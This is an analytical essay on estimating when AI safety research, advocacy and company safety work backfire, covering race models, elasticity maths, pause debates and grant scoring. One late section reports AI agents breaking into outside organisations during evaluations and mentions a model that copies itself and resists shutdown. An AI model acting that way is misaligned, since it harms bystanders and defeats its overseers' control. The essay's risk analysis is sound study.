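The example also treats holding back as permanent. If safety improves gradually and the developer deploys as soon as the risk reaches 20%, an extra project makes deployment happen sooner without changing the risk at that point. The developer has then used the whole safety gain to move faster, leaving only the harm from the lost time.

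### The response elasticity

Most projects make AI slightly safer and don't tip a deployment decision on their own. For these, a modeller can write

risk = risk-taking ÷ safety productivity

Risk-taking covers everything developers do that increases the danger, such as moving faster, testing less or deploying earlier. Safety productivity measures how well the available methods protect against that danger, so doubling it halves the risk if developers don't change their behaviour. The response elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which risk-taking rises when safety productivity rises by 1%. If research multiplies productivity by m, the risk is multiplied by m^(ε − 1), and the research backfires only if ε is above 1.

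| Response elasticity | Change in risk if productivity rises 10% |
|---|---|
| −0.3 (developers become more careful) | −11.7% |
| 0 (no response) | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | −4.7% |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +1.9% |

For a small project, this amounts to multiplying the direct risk reduction by 1 − ε. When the risk is large, the modeller should apply the formula to the cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), because applying it to the probability P could give an answer above 100%.

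An uncertain threshold also produces an elasticity. Suppose outsiders think the developer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 40%. At a risk of 30%, the developer has a one-in-three chance of deploying, so the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Cutting the risk to 27% raises the chance of deployment to 43% and the probability of catastrophe to 11.7%, an elasticity of about 2.5. If the risk starts at 15%, the developer will probably deploy anyway, and the elasticity for the same proportional cut is only about 0.55. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would deploy regardless, the elasticity at 30% falls from 2.5 to about 0.7, and the research reduces the probability of catastrophe.

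Research can also make developers more careful. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* accepted that compensation above 100% was realistic, but argued that developers who agree about the danger are less likely to include one who underestimates it and deploys. The commenter thought much technical safety work helps people reach that agreement. Suppose three developers will each deploy a system only if they put its risk below 20%, and their estimates are 10%, 30% and 30%. The first would deploy. Research that convinced all three that the risk was 30% would stop the first developer without making the system any safer. So a modeller might give a project that measures danger a lower elasticity than one that reduces it, unless the measurements are likely to show that developers have been too cautious.

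Timing affects the response too. If a developer has committed to a release and outsiders then find a way to make it safer, the developer has little left to adjust. But if the developer expected outside help, it may already have cut its own safety work.

### Races between developers who trade safety for speed

Competition gives developers a reason to trade a safety gain for speed. The best-known model of this is "Racing to the precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each of n developers has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. A parameter called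 enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a rival to win, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

When the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chose more safety than this, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

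Suppose research lets developers buy 10% more safety for the same loss of speed. The leader gives up as much speed as before, its safety rises to 0.44, and the risk falls to 56%. The developers haven't used any of the improvement to go faster. The same holds on average when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, which is larger when safety is cheaper relative to capability. For μ below e,

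disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

With two developers and enmity of 1, raising μ from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the risk from 83% to 82%. With five developers and μ at 0.5, the risk is 92%.

The answer changes if the research protects every system without slowing development. Suppose it adds 0.1 to everyone's chance of avoiding disaster. The leader in the example would like to keep its own safety at 0.4, for a total of 0.5. But the runner-up could then win with a total just under 0.3, which it would prefer to losing, worth 0.25. So the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3, and the risk stays at 60%. The research has to add more than 0.2 before the risk falls. By then the leader has cut its own safety to 0.2, and even a runner-up with no safety of its own couldn't overtake it, so it has no reason to cut further.

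Robert Trager and four co-authors built a more general model of this trade-off, which users can explore in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the main result. When a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance, companies respond by choosing higher performance and accepting more risk to get it, and competition can cancel the safety benefit entirely.

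Companies can't respond this way if they are already at what the article calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce the risk. Companies with little concern for safety are the most likely to be at the boundary, so research may do the most good when developers are reckless. Careful companies have room to take more risk, which may cancel out a small safety improvement. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the boundary, which would let even reckless companies respond.

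According to Modeling Cooperation, better safety backfires in this model, raising the total risk rather than just failing to lower it, only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical form determines who wins. The organisation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. That is a reason to put most of the probability on values of ε below 1. It doesn't rule out higher values, because the judgement concerns one family of race models and the threshold example produces backfire without a race.

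### When less danger leads to more risk

In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, making a technology less hazardous encourages firms to develop it further or faster. In the second paper, however, faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Developing the technology creates a hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while using what they have already built is safe. In one example the hazard grows exponentially, starting at λ₀ and rising at rate κ. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point where

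hazard = β + γ/2

Here β is the growth in profit from better technology and γ measures how strongly a firm's market share depends on being ahead. Adding up the hazard until that point gives

cumulative hazard = (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ

The starting hazard has a minus sign in the formula for cumulative hazard, so making the technology safer at the outset increases the cumulative hazard if the firms go all the way to the limit. With β at 0.3, γ at 1 and κ at 0.4, a starting hazard of 0.2 gives a cumulative hazard of 1.5, or a 78% chance of disaster. Halving the starting hazard raises that chance to 83%, whereas it would have fallen to 53% if the firms had stopped at the same point as before. The firms' response corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2.

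Competition raises the overall danger, but the backfire doesn't depend on it. With γ at zero, when being ahead has no effect on market share, halving the starting hazard raises the chance of disaster from 22% to 39%, a bigger increase than with competition. The result does require a technology that can always be developed further and become more dangerous. If development had an endpoint, firms that had reached it couldn't respond to better safety by continuing, much like companies at the performance boundary. The firms also care only about their profits, and they may stop before the limit, so 1.2 illustrates how backfire could happen and is not an estimate for AI.

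In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. Each firm can at any time set its speed of development anywhere from zero to one. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is above that threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

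The firms may race at full speed or pace themselves, which from a level start means keeping their capabilities in line with safety and running no risk. Which of these is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy) depends on the hazard of running ahead:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are possible.
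- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The hazard lies between the two cut-offs, 0.5 and 1, so the firms might race or pace. If research speeds up safety progress, raising g to 0.6, the cut-offs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard is now above both, and racing is no longer an equilibrium because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. They use the extra safety to move faster, but they stay level with the threshold, so the risk stays at zero.

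Now suppose the research halves the hazard to 0.45 and leaves the speed of safety progress at 0.5. The firms can no longer sustain permanent pacing, and racing is an equilibrium. If they race forever at a constant hazard, disaster is eventually certain, so research that made each moment less dangerous could raise the eventual risk from zero to 100%.

The modeller therefore needs to ask what a project would change. Learning how to align stronger systems might let safety catch up with capabilities sooner. Better ways to contain a misbehaving system might instead make developers less afraid to advance capabilities before safety catches up. Many projects do some of both. Transparency also matters. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

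### How large the response might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this response with a model of three AI companies. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research while AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Reaching that level earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Delay gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn protects all later systems. In the baseline, the companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research, the progression takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

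If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies didn't respond, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher rates of learning that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain, an elasticity of roughly 0.3.

Gan also considers making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The companies then put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%. Under Gan's equations, it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%, so the race again cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

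Better safety research can also slow the companies down, which is a negative elasticity. When safety research is less productive than in the baseline, the companies race as fast as the model allows, because a month's delay would add too little safety. Improving the research to the baseline level would slow them down. Beyond the baseline, further improvements leave less danger for delay to remove, so the companies speed up again. A single elasticity therefore won't describe every improvement, even within one model.

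The 0.3 figure depends on assumptions and is not a measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. The model also fixes the share spent on safety, so companies can't respond to outside research by cutting their own safety research. If they do, the true elasticity is higher.

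In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. A safety technique that saves companies money acts partly like extra resources, so its effect on risk might depend on market size in the same way.

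### What an experiment found about racing behaviour

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played competing technology companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

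The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

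The researchers had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

This null result is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the response elasticity. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% cuts the chance of a setback by a third if behaviour stays the same, and the researchers couldn't detect a change in behaviour. That is consistent with an elasticity of zero but doesn't establish it. They added the 10% group later to test a prediction that behaviour would differ more at low risk. Players in that group appeared somewhat more willing to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds.

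The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis. When the race was level, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when first-round choices were excluded (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe rose with the size of their lead.

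The experiment can't show how AI companies would respond to better safety research. Its participants were individuals playing a short game for small stakes, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. Because each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move as causal. The experiment is a reason for cost-effectiveness models to include the possibility that developers copy each other's risk-taking, but it doesn't provide a value for ε.

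### Adding the response to a Monte Carlo model

Since nobody has measured the response elasticity for AI developers, a modeller should draw it from a distribution and, for a small project, multiply the direct risk reduction by 1 − ε in each draw. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 is a reasonable starting point. The mean is somewhat above the 0.3 in Gan's model, to account for companies cutting their own safety work. The spread allows for developers who become more careful and for elasticities above 1. These inputs are a judgement, and a modeller working on a particular project should change them.

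Suppose a project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points if developers didn't respond. With this distribution, it lowers the probability by 0.005 points on average and backfires in about 11% of draws. In the separate-probability method's terms, s is 89%, b is about 0.0058 points and h is about 0.0019 points. All three follow from the direct effect and the distribution of ε, so the modeller doesn't have to guess them separately.

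Backfire is mild if the elasticity follows a normal distribution, but it could be much worse if the project pushes a developer across a deployment threshold. A mixture distribution can account for this. If 5% of draws have an elasticity of 2.5, as in the example with the uncertain threshold, and the rest come from the normal distribution, the average elasticity is 0.6 and the project keeps 40% of its direct benefit instead of 50%. The project breaks even when the high-elasticity draws make up 25% of the total. If a project is large enough to determine on its own whether a developer deploys, it is better to model the threshold directly, including the chance that somebody else would have deployed.

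The shortcut works only for small changes, so large projects also need the full formula, m^(ε − 1). If a research programme doubled safety productivity and the elasticity were exactly 0.5, 71% of the original risk would remain. Drawing the elasticity from the normal distribution instead leaves 73% on average, because high draws add more risk than low draws remove.

The elasticity also affects how much capabilities spillover a project can cause before it does net harm. In the earlier example, a project with a direct benefit of 0.01 points broke even if it brought advanced AI forward by 1.8 days. If developers offset half of that benefit, the break-even point falls to 0.9 days. If ε already includes developers moving faster because they feel safer, the spillover estimate should cover only the acceleration that comes from making AI more capable. Including their faster pace in the lost days as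 well would count it twice.

A funder with several projects should usually draw ε once and apply it to every project that affects the same developers in the same way, as with any other shared reason for backfire.

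## Estimating backfire from advocacy and from work inside AI companies

For technical research, modellers can start from growth rates or a race model, but they have no similar equation for how a petition affects a government or how a respected safety team affects its employer's reputation. They have to rely on people's judgement for these inputs, and how they collect and combine those judgements can determine whether a project looks good or bad.

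### Collecting the judgements

A sensible starting point is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the project to help estimate how often such work does harm. Suppose a modeller finds eight past campaigns to restrict a dangerous technology and judges that one made the danger worse. If the modeller considered every rate of harm equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after the eight cases is 20%, with a 90% interval from 4% to 43%.

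That 20% is the chance of backfire among all campaigns, including those that had no effect. If five of the eight had no effect, the harmful campaign was one of three that did, and the same method gives a 40% chance of backfire given an effect. The 40% is the estimate of 1 − s. A modeller who uses 20% for 1 − s and then multiplies by 1 − q discounts twice for the campaigns that had no effect.

The estimate depends more on the choice of cases than on the arithmetic. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI development, summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Gerald Monroe cited nuclear weapons as evidence that a pause was impossible, since many countries had built them. David Manheim argued the opposite, citing arms limitation treaties and the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Both were arguing about whether governments can restrict a technology, so their cases are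 weak evidence of how often asking for restrictions does harm. It helps to write down the rule for including a case before looking at how the cases turned out.

The modeller should then ask several people for q, s, b and h separately, before they hear one another's answers. Suppose three judges agree about q and b but differ about the rest:

| Judge | Chance of a good effect (s) | Harm relative to benefit (h/b) | Average effect, if there is one |
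|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | +0.85b |
| B | 80% | 1 | +0.60b |
| C | 55% | 5 | −1.70b |

The three results average −0.08b, so the project does slight harm in expectation. But if the modeller averages the inputs first, s is 75% and the harm is about 2.2 times the benefit, which gives +0.21b. Averaging the inputs loses the fact that the judge who gives harm the highest probability also expects the most harm. If the judges are equally credible, the modeller should calculate each judge's result and average those.

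The answer here depends almost entirely on Judge C, so the judges should also give their reasons. C may know of a specific politician who would turn against regulation, which other people could check, or may just be pessimistic about campaigns.

Most people who know enough to estimate the backfire from a campaign or a company's safety team have a stake in the estimate. Campaigners want to believe that campaigning works, company employees have salaries and shares, and public critics of either would find it awkward to report that the harm was small. Excluding all of them would leave few informed judges, so the modeller can instead show how the result changes when each group is left out.

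A single figure for backfire often combines several routes to harm or omits what it is conditional on. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki page, puts the "risk of backfire" at 30–40% and political feasibility at 15–25%. If 35% is the chance that a pause would do harm once enacted, and governments have a 20% chance of enacting one, the chance of a harmful pause is 7%. If 35% describes the campaign as a whole, the risk is five times as high. Anyone who uses the number in a model has to pick one reading, and people who later copy it from that model may not know there was a choice. Rethink Priorities' 70% chance of a good effect is a placeholder that could also easily be mistaken for an assessment.

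A modeller cannot get the chance that a project backfires just by combining the probabilities of each route to harm. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of causing harm, there is a 27% chance that at least one does, but the project backfires only if it does more harm than good.

### Would a pause make things worse?

The campaign for a pause has attracted more detailed predictions of backfire than any other form of AI safety advocacy. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a government moratorium on AI research would raise the risk of catastrophe. Belrose predicted that researchers would have to test their safety methods on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, and that capabilities research would move underground and to countries with looser rules. Computer chips would keep improving, because most proposals did not restrict them,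 and developers could use the better chips to make a sudden leap in capabilities as soon as the pause ended. Belrose considers sudden leaps the main source of danger because they leave little time to notice and correct mistakes.

The argument about chips depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose assumed that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which means a 16-fold improvement over ten years but about 15% over six months. The worry that researchers would have only weak models to study also applies less now, because a pause beginning in late 2026 would leave them with much stronger systems than GPT-4.

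Belrose based her claim that safety research suffers without advanced models on the period before 2020, when the field had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, produced mostly dead ends. Daniel Filan objected that some of that work had anticipated the direction of modern research. The comparison is also confounded because the field was far smaller then and might have achieved little even with better models.

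Several participants in the debate proposed pauses designed to avoid these problems. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over the next group. Researchers would then have advanced models to work on, and less careful rivals would not overtake the leaders. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. Manheim preferred to pause until governments had set up a regulator that could examine new models.

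Matthew Barnett worried about the opposite failure, a pause that governments never lift, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. Belrose opposes even a worldwide pause because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent global tyranny. Manheim replied that no arms treaty has done that so far. Scott Alexander thinks the fear is silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work. His argument is persuasive about the likely outcome, but a small chance of permanent tyranny could still contribute a lot to h.

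Much of the disagreement is about how much safety researchers would achieve with the extra time. Belrose thinks they are already doing well, so a delay would help little. Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wants a long pause because he thinks humanity is radically unprepared, on a technical level, for AI smarter than people. The debate convinced Manheim that the two sides differ mostly in their predictions, not their values. If so, a modeller can represent both sides with the same equations and different numbers for b and h.

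### From a pause to a campaign for one

A campaign for an AI pause can do harm even if the pause itself would be good. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht argues that a worthwhile pause requires an enforceable international treaty, but that American politics is much more likely to produce a national moratorium. The coalition behind such a law would include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and each of these concerns has a bigger constituency than catastrophic risk. Politicians facing an election would pass the popular moratorium and postpone the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, where American voters have no say.

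Supporters find this exasperating. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The complaint is justified in a debate about which policy would be best. But a funder needs to know which policy the campaign would bring about, and Belrose made a fair point on this in 2023, telling a critic that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow.

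Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an international pause by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of an American-only pause by 0.4 points. If an international pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 3 points and an American-only pause would raise it by 1 point, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.003 points through the first and raises it by 0.004 points through the second, so it increases the risk by 0.001 points overall. If an American-only pause would instead lower the risk by 0.5 points, the campaign lowers the total risk by 0.005 points.

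Whether a national pause would raise or lower the risk is therefore crucial. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Because Chinese developers learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already proved, a slowdown in the United States would slow them as well, and ChinaTalk concludes that the American lead would probably survive. This counts only partly against Leicht's prediction, because the estimate covers moderate restrictions and delayed releases, not a complete halt, which would give rivals much more time to catch up.

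*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* also predicts that America's national security establishment would oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht replied that this would require security officials strong enough to delay a popular law for the sake of a treaty, but not strong or interested enough to stop it outright. He also doubted that a president would veto a pause that 60 senators supported. A commenter pointed out that the data-centre moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez already includes limits on chip exports. Leicht had acknowledged those limits in his essay, but argued that they don't stop supply chains from moving or existing chips from ending up in other countries.

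The critic also objects to the baseline, arguing that an anti-AI movement is growing anyway, so people worried about extinction may as well join and try to steer it. If they have little influence over the movement, the critic adds, there isn't much to worry about. That follows for the harm done by the movement's laws, since those laws would have passed without them. Leicht's remaining worry is that they could damage their own cause by association, which could happen even if they had very little influence over anyone else.

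### What could show a backlash

The claim about damage by association is at least testable. Campaigners often hope for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Leicht argues that this requires moderates who share the radicals' goals, and that the moratorium bill had no such moderates. Moderate Democrats attacked it within hours, and condemning it could give politicians an easy way to show that they aren't against technology. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* adds that opponents could use the bill as proof that all AI regulation is left-wing populism.

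These are plausible mechanisms supported by a few examples. The hostile senators might have opposed any strong AI regulation, in which case the bill only revealed their views.

Opinion polls don't show whether advocacy backfires either. A Gallup survey in May 2026, reported by Platformer, found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, 73% said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. These results suggest that the public is receptive to campaigns, but they don't measure how much a campaign changes opinion, which a model needs to estimate. Opposition to data centres also may not reflect concern about extinction, since some people may object to their water use.

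A survey experiment would come closer to measuring backfire. The researcher would show a campaign's message to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then ask everyone whether they support a moderate measure, such as independent audits of AI companies. If support is around 50%, reliably detecting a fall of two percentage points takes about 9,800 people in each half. Even a clear result would describe voters just after they had read a message, whereas the backlash Leicht predicts would happen among legislators over several years. A modeller should therefore use a wide range for this input even with such a study, and a wider one without it.

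Even a small input can matter. Suppose the campaign in the example, which lowers the risk by 0.005 points, also discredits ordinary safety regulation and makes it half a percentage point less likely to pass. If that regulation would have lowered the risk by one point, the backlash adds 0.005 points of risk and cancels the whole benefit.

### The campaign to pace AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." By the end of the month, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's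 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The government's public response that autumn was hostile. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. President Trump then called the companies' concerns "a hoax", and his former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer rivals (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

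This may not have been a backfire, because a hostile response was likely whether or not campaigning had made the government more hostile. In May, two months before the letter, Trump had already postponed an order setting up voluntary government tests of new models, partly because he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China (CyberScoop, *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). The September remarks were also a response to Amodei's essay, not the employees' letter.

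The episode should change a modeller's mind only slightly. As a rough example, suppose a modeller initially thinks there is a 20% chance that such campaigns harden the government's position. Suppose also that a response like September's was 90% likely if they do and 80% likely if they don't. The modeller's estimate should then rise to about 22%.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Crediting the letter with this good news would require further evidence, just as blaming it for Trump's remarks would.

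The episode is more useful for identifying how harm can occur. When company leaders ask for regulation, opponents can accuse them of protecting their market position, an accusation that is harder to make against an unpaid protester. The effect also depends on who is in power. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and NDTV reported that investors expected closer scrutiny of data centres. A campaign associated with one party may provoke one government and persuade the next, so a modeller should estimate s separately for each party in government and weight the results by each party's chance of holding power.

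### Safety work at the companies building AI

Critics of safety work inside leading AI companies argue that it improves a company's reputation for safety more than the safety of its systems. They think nobody can make general-purpose AI reliably safe at the speed companies are developing it, but a visible safety team reassures customers, investors and regulators, who then allow the company to continue. The team also attracts conscientious researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, and it solves problems that would have put customers off, so products reach the market sooner. RLHF is the usual example of a safety technique that sped up products in this way.

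This argument assumes that the technical work achieves very little. Defenders of the work think some methods could control AI systems for long enough to get useful safety research out of them, even if the methods would eventually fail on much stronger systems. They also expect companies to take warning signs more seriously if worried people work there. Safety work also doesn't always reassure people, since a team that tests for dangerous abilities and reports what it finds could make its employer look less safe.

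A modeller can estimate a safety team's direct effect on risk separately from its effect on regulation. Suppose the team directly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, but its reputation makes binding regulation half a percentage point less likely. If that regulation would have lowered the risk by two points, the team's effect on regulation raises the risk by 0.01 points, and the team still does good on balance. It breaks even when it makes regulation a full percentage point less likely. Outsiders may also be unable to tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If so, improving an existing team adds real safety but little extra reassurance, while founding a company's first safety team adds a good deal of both.

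Defenders also argue that, if the critics were right, AI companies should spend less on safety, which seems hard to believe. This is a good challenge, but it doesn't refute the critics, because the effect of a cut depends on where the money would go. If a company would spend it on making models more capable, the cut could raise the risk even if the safety team's reassuring effect does more harm than its technical work does good. A critic can therefore consistently want the company to keep its safety budget and want a particular researcher to work for a regulator instead. For the researcher, the relevant comparison is between the two jobs, allowing for whoever would fill the one they turn down.

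Staff can also move towards safety work. UA.News reports that Anthropic used its delay to transfer dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The account comes from Amodei, who is well informed but has a large stake, since his company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. It would help to know whether the engineers stay in their new jobs once training starts.

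Schmied mentions the largest claim against safety work, that it contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three cases aren't independent, since many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI, and they can't show how often ordinary grants backfire.

They suggest that a few unusual effects could outweigh everything else the field has done. Suppose the three companies brought advanced AI forward by a year, and a lost year adds 2 percentage points of risk. The companies would have to lower the risk by more than 2 points through safer practice to make up for it. Whether they have done so depends on what would have happened without them. If companies with no interest in safety would have been leading instead, the founders may have done a great deal of good, but if nobody else would have pushed so hard for another decade, they probably did harm. A model of a training programme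 whose graduates mostly join AI companies has to include this effect, although a model of a grant for one research paper can leave it out.

### When the safety test causes the accident

Safety tests meant to help developers understand dangerous abilities have already harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

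A modeller therefore can't assume that testing never does harm. But a modeller can't estimate a probability per test from the breaches alone, because that requires the total number of comparable tests, including those in which nothing went wrong. The breaches aren't enough to estimate h either, because a break-in harms the organisation that suffers it but may have almost no effect on the probability of a global catastrophe.

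Suppose a testing programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 points and has a 1% chance of causing a serious breach. The programme breaks even when a breach would raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points. That increase seems large for the kind of break-in that occurred in 2026, but not for an escape by a system that could copy itself and resist shutdown. The estimate of h should therefore rise with the abilities of the model being tested. The modeller should also count the damage to victims, which a calculation of catastrophe risk alone leaves out.

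The net harm depends on what would have happened without the test. An untested model might have done the same thing after its release, with more people using it and fewer monitoring it. Accidents can also alarm people into acting, and The Straits Times describes Amodei's call for a slowdown as coming amid recent hacks by AI agents. A modeller may count this effect as a benefit only to the extent that a properly contained test would not have given the same warning.

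### Scoring grants instead of modelling them

Grantmakers often have to decide with less analysis than this. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) describes its method in *Our grantmaking process*. One grantmaker investigates each application, scores it from −5 to +5 and writes an assessment. Other fund managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, subject to checks on matters such as charity law.

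Reviewers can give a negative score to a grant they think would do harm, which a scale from 0 to 5 would not allow. The high threshold also provides some protection, because a project whose benefits and harms look about equal will score near zero and fall below it.

The fund is willing to support work that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, so a reviewer has to give such a project +5 when its expected value is very high. If scores were simple expected values on a scale where +5 was the best possible outcome, a project with a 90% chance of achieving nothing could score at most 0.5.

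Averaging can hide a serious objection. If three managers give a grant +5 and a fourth gives it −2, the average is 3.25 and the grant passes, even though the fourth may be the only one who has noticed a danger. The limit at −5 also repeats the clipping error, this time at the harmful end of the distribution. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of being worth 4 points and a 10% chance of doing 40 points of harm. Its expected value is −0.4, but a reviewer who counts the harm as −5, because the scale goes no lower, gets +3.1 and approves it.

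ARM Fund partly deals with this by trying to screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks. It contrasts itself with a venture capital firm, whose investments usually return zero at worst. Its main concerns are work that could significantly speed up AI progress and work that could help companies with safety-washing. ARM Fund doesn't quantify "sufficiently high" or "large", so two managers could apply the screen quite differently.

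A fund that adopts a numerical threshold for backfire risk should check how many good grants it would reject. Suppose the rule excludes any project with a 5% chance of doing five times as much harm as its likely benefit, b. Such a project still has an expected value of +0.70b, and would break even only if the harm were 19 times the benefit. For a funder who cares about expected value, it makes more sense to use the rule to decide which projects need a causal chain built than to reject projects outright.

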